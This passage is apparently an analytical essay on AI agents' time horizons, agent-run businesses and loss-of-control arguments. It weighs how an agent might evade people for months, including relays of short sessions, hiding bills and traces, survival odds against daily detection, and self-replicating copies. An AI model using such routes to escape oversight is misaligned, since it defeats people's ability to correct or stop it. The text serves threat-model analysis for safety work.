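Staying coherent gets harder as an agent has more open commitments and as those commitments stay open longer. Mona has to remember bread it ordered yesterday, while Luna, the agent running the shop in San Francisco, had to apply an attendance policy written months earlier. Good records help with both. A harness can start a new session for each cycle and show it the current stock, outstanding orders and staff rules. Each session then needs to last a few minutes at most, but someone has to decide in advance which records the agent will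 need.

### Time horizons and loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. One argument for expecting it is that time horizons have grown quickly, so agents may soon complete tasks that take people months. Such an agent, the argument goes, could also support itself and evade people for months. Backlund and Petersson had a related concern when they designed Vending-Bench, because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire money.

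The last step of the argument doesn't follow. An agent might do months of human programming in a day, but staying hidden for months requires ongoing work. The agent would have to keep paying for computers, remember what it had told different people, and react when someone changed a password or noticed an odd bill. A time horizon measured on self-contained software tasks is weak evidence that it could do this. The businesses run by agents suggest that this is still hard, since people had to correct the agents even though the businesses had legal owners and friendly staff.

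But a lack of endurance wouldn't prevent all the harm. An agent could break into a system or copy confidential files within hours. For work that can be done this quickly, a long time horizon is a relevant warning even if the agent would later lose track of its plan. Anyone arguing about loss of control therefore has to specify whether the danger lies in a task the agent can finish or in activity it must sustain.

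A relay of short sessions might also provide the missing endurance. Each session would read a file describing the goal and the current state, work for an hour, update the file and start the next session. The C compiler shows that a relay can sustain a large project for two weeks. A relay might be better at preserving the goal than the limits on how to pursue it. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries lost instructions about what to leave alone far more often than instructions about what to build.

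The compiler is an encouraging example for a relay because its agents could see a test fail and try again. A hidden agent has no test suite for staying unnoticed, and one serious mistake may end its run. If people have a 1% chance of finding and stopping it each day, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days but only about a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. Starting a new session every hour doesn't improve these odds, because the bills and traces from earlier sessions remain.

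Making copies of itself could improve an agent's odds of lasting the year. If ten copies ran independently with the same daily risk, the chance that at least one lasted the year would be about 23%. That is optimistic for the agent, since finding one copy would probably help people find the others. But if copies can start new copies, no single copy has to last the year. Each copy only has to start one replacement, on average, before someone stops it. Whether agents can do this depends on their access to computers and money and on how closely people are watching. Neither METR's time horizon nor a simulated vending machine test measures this ability.
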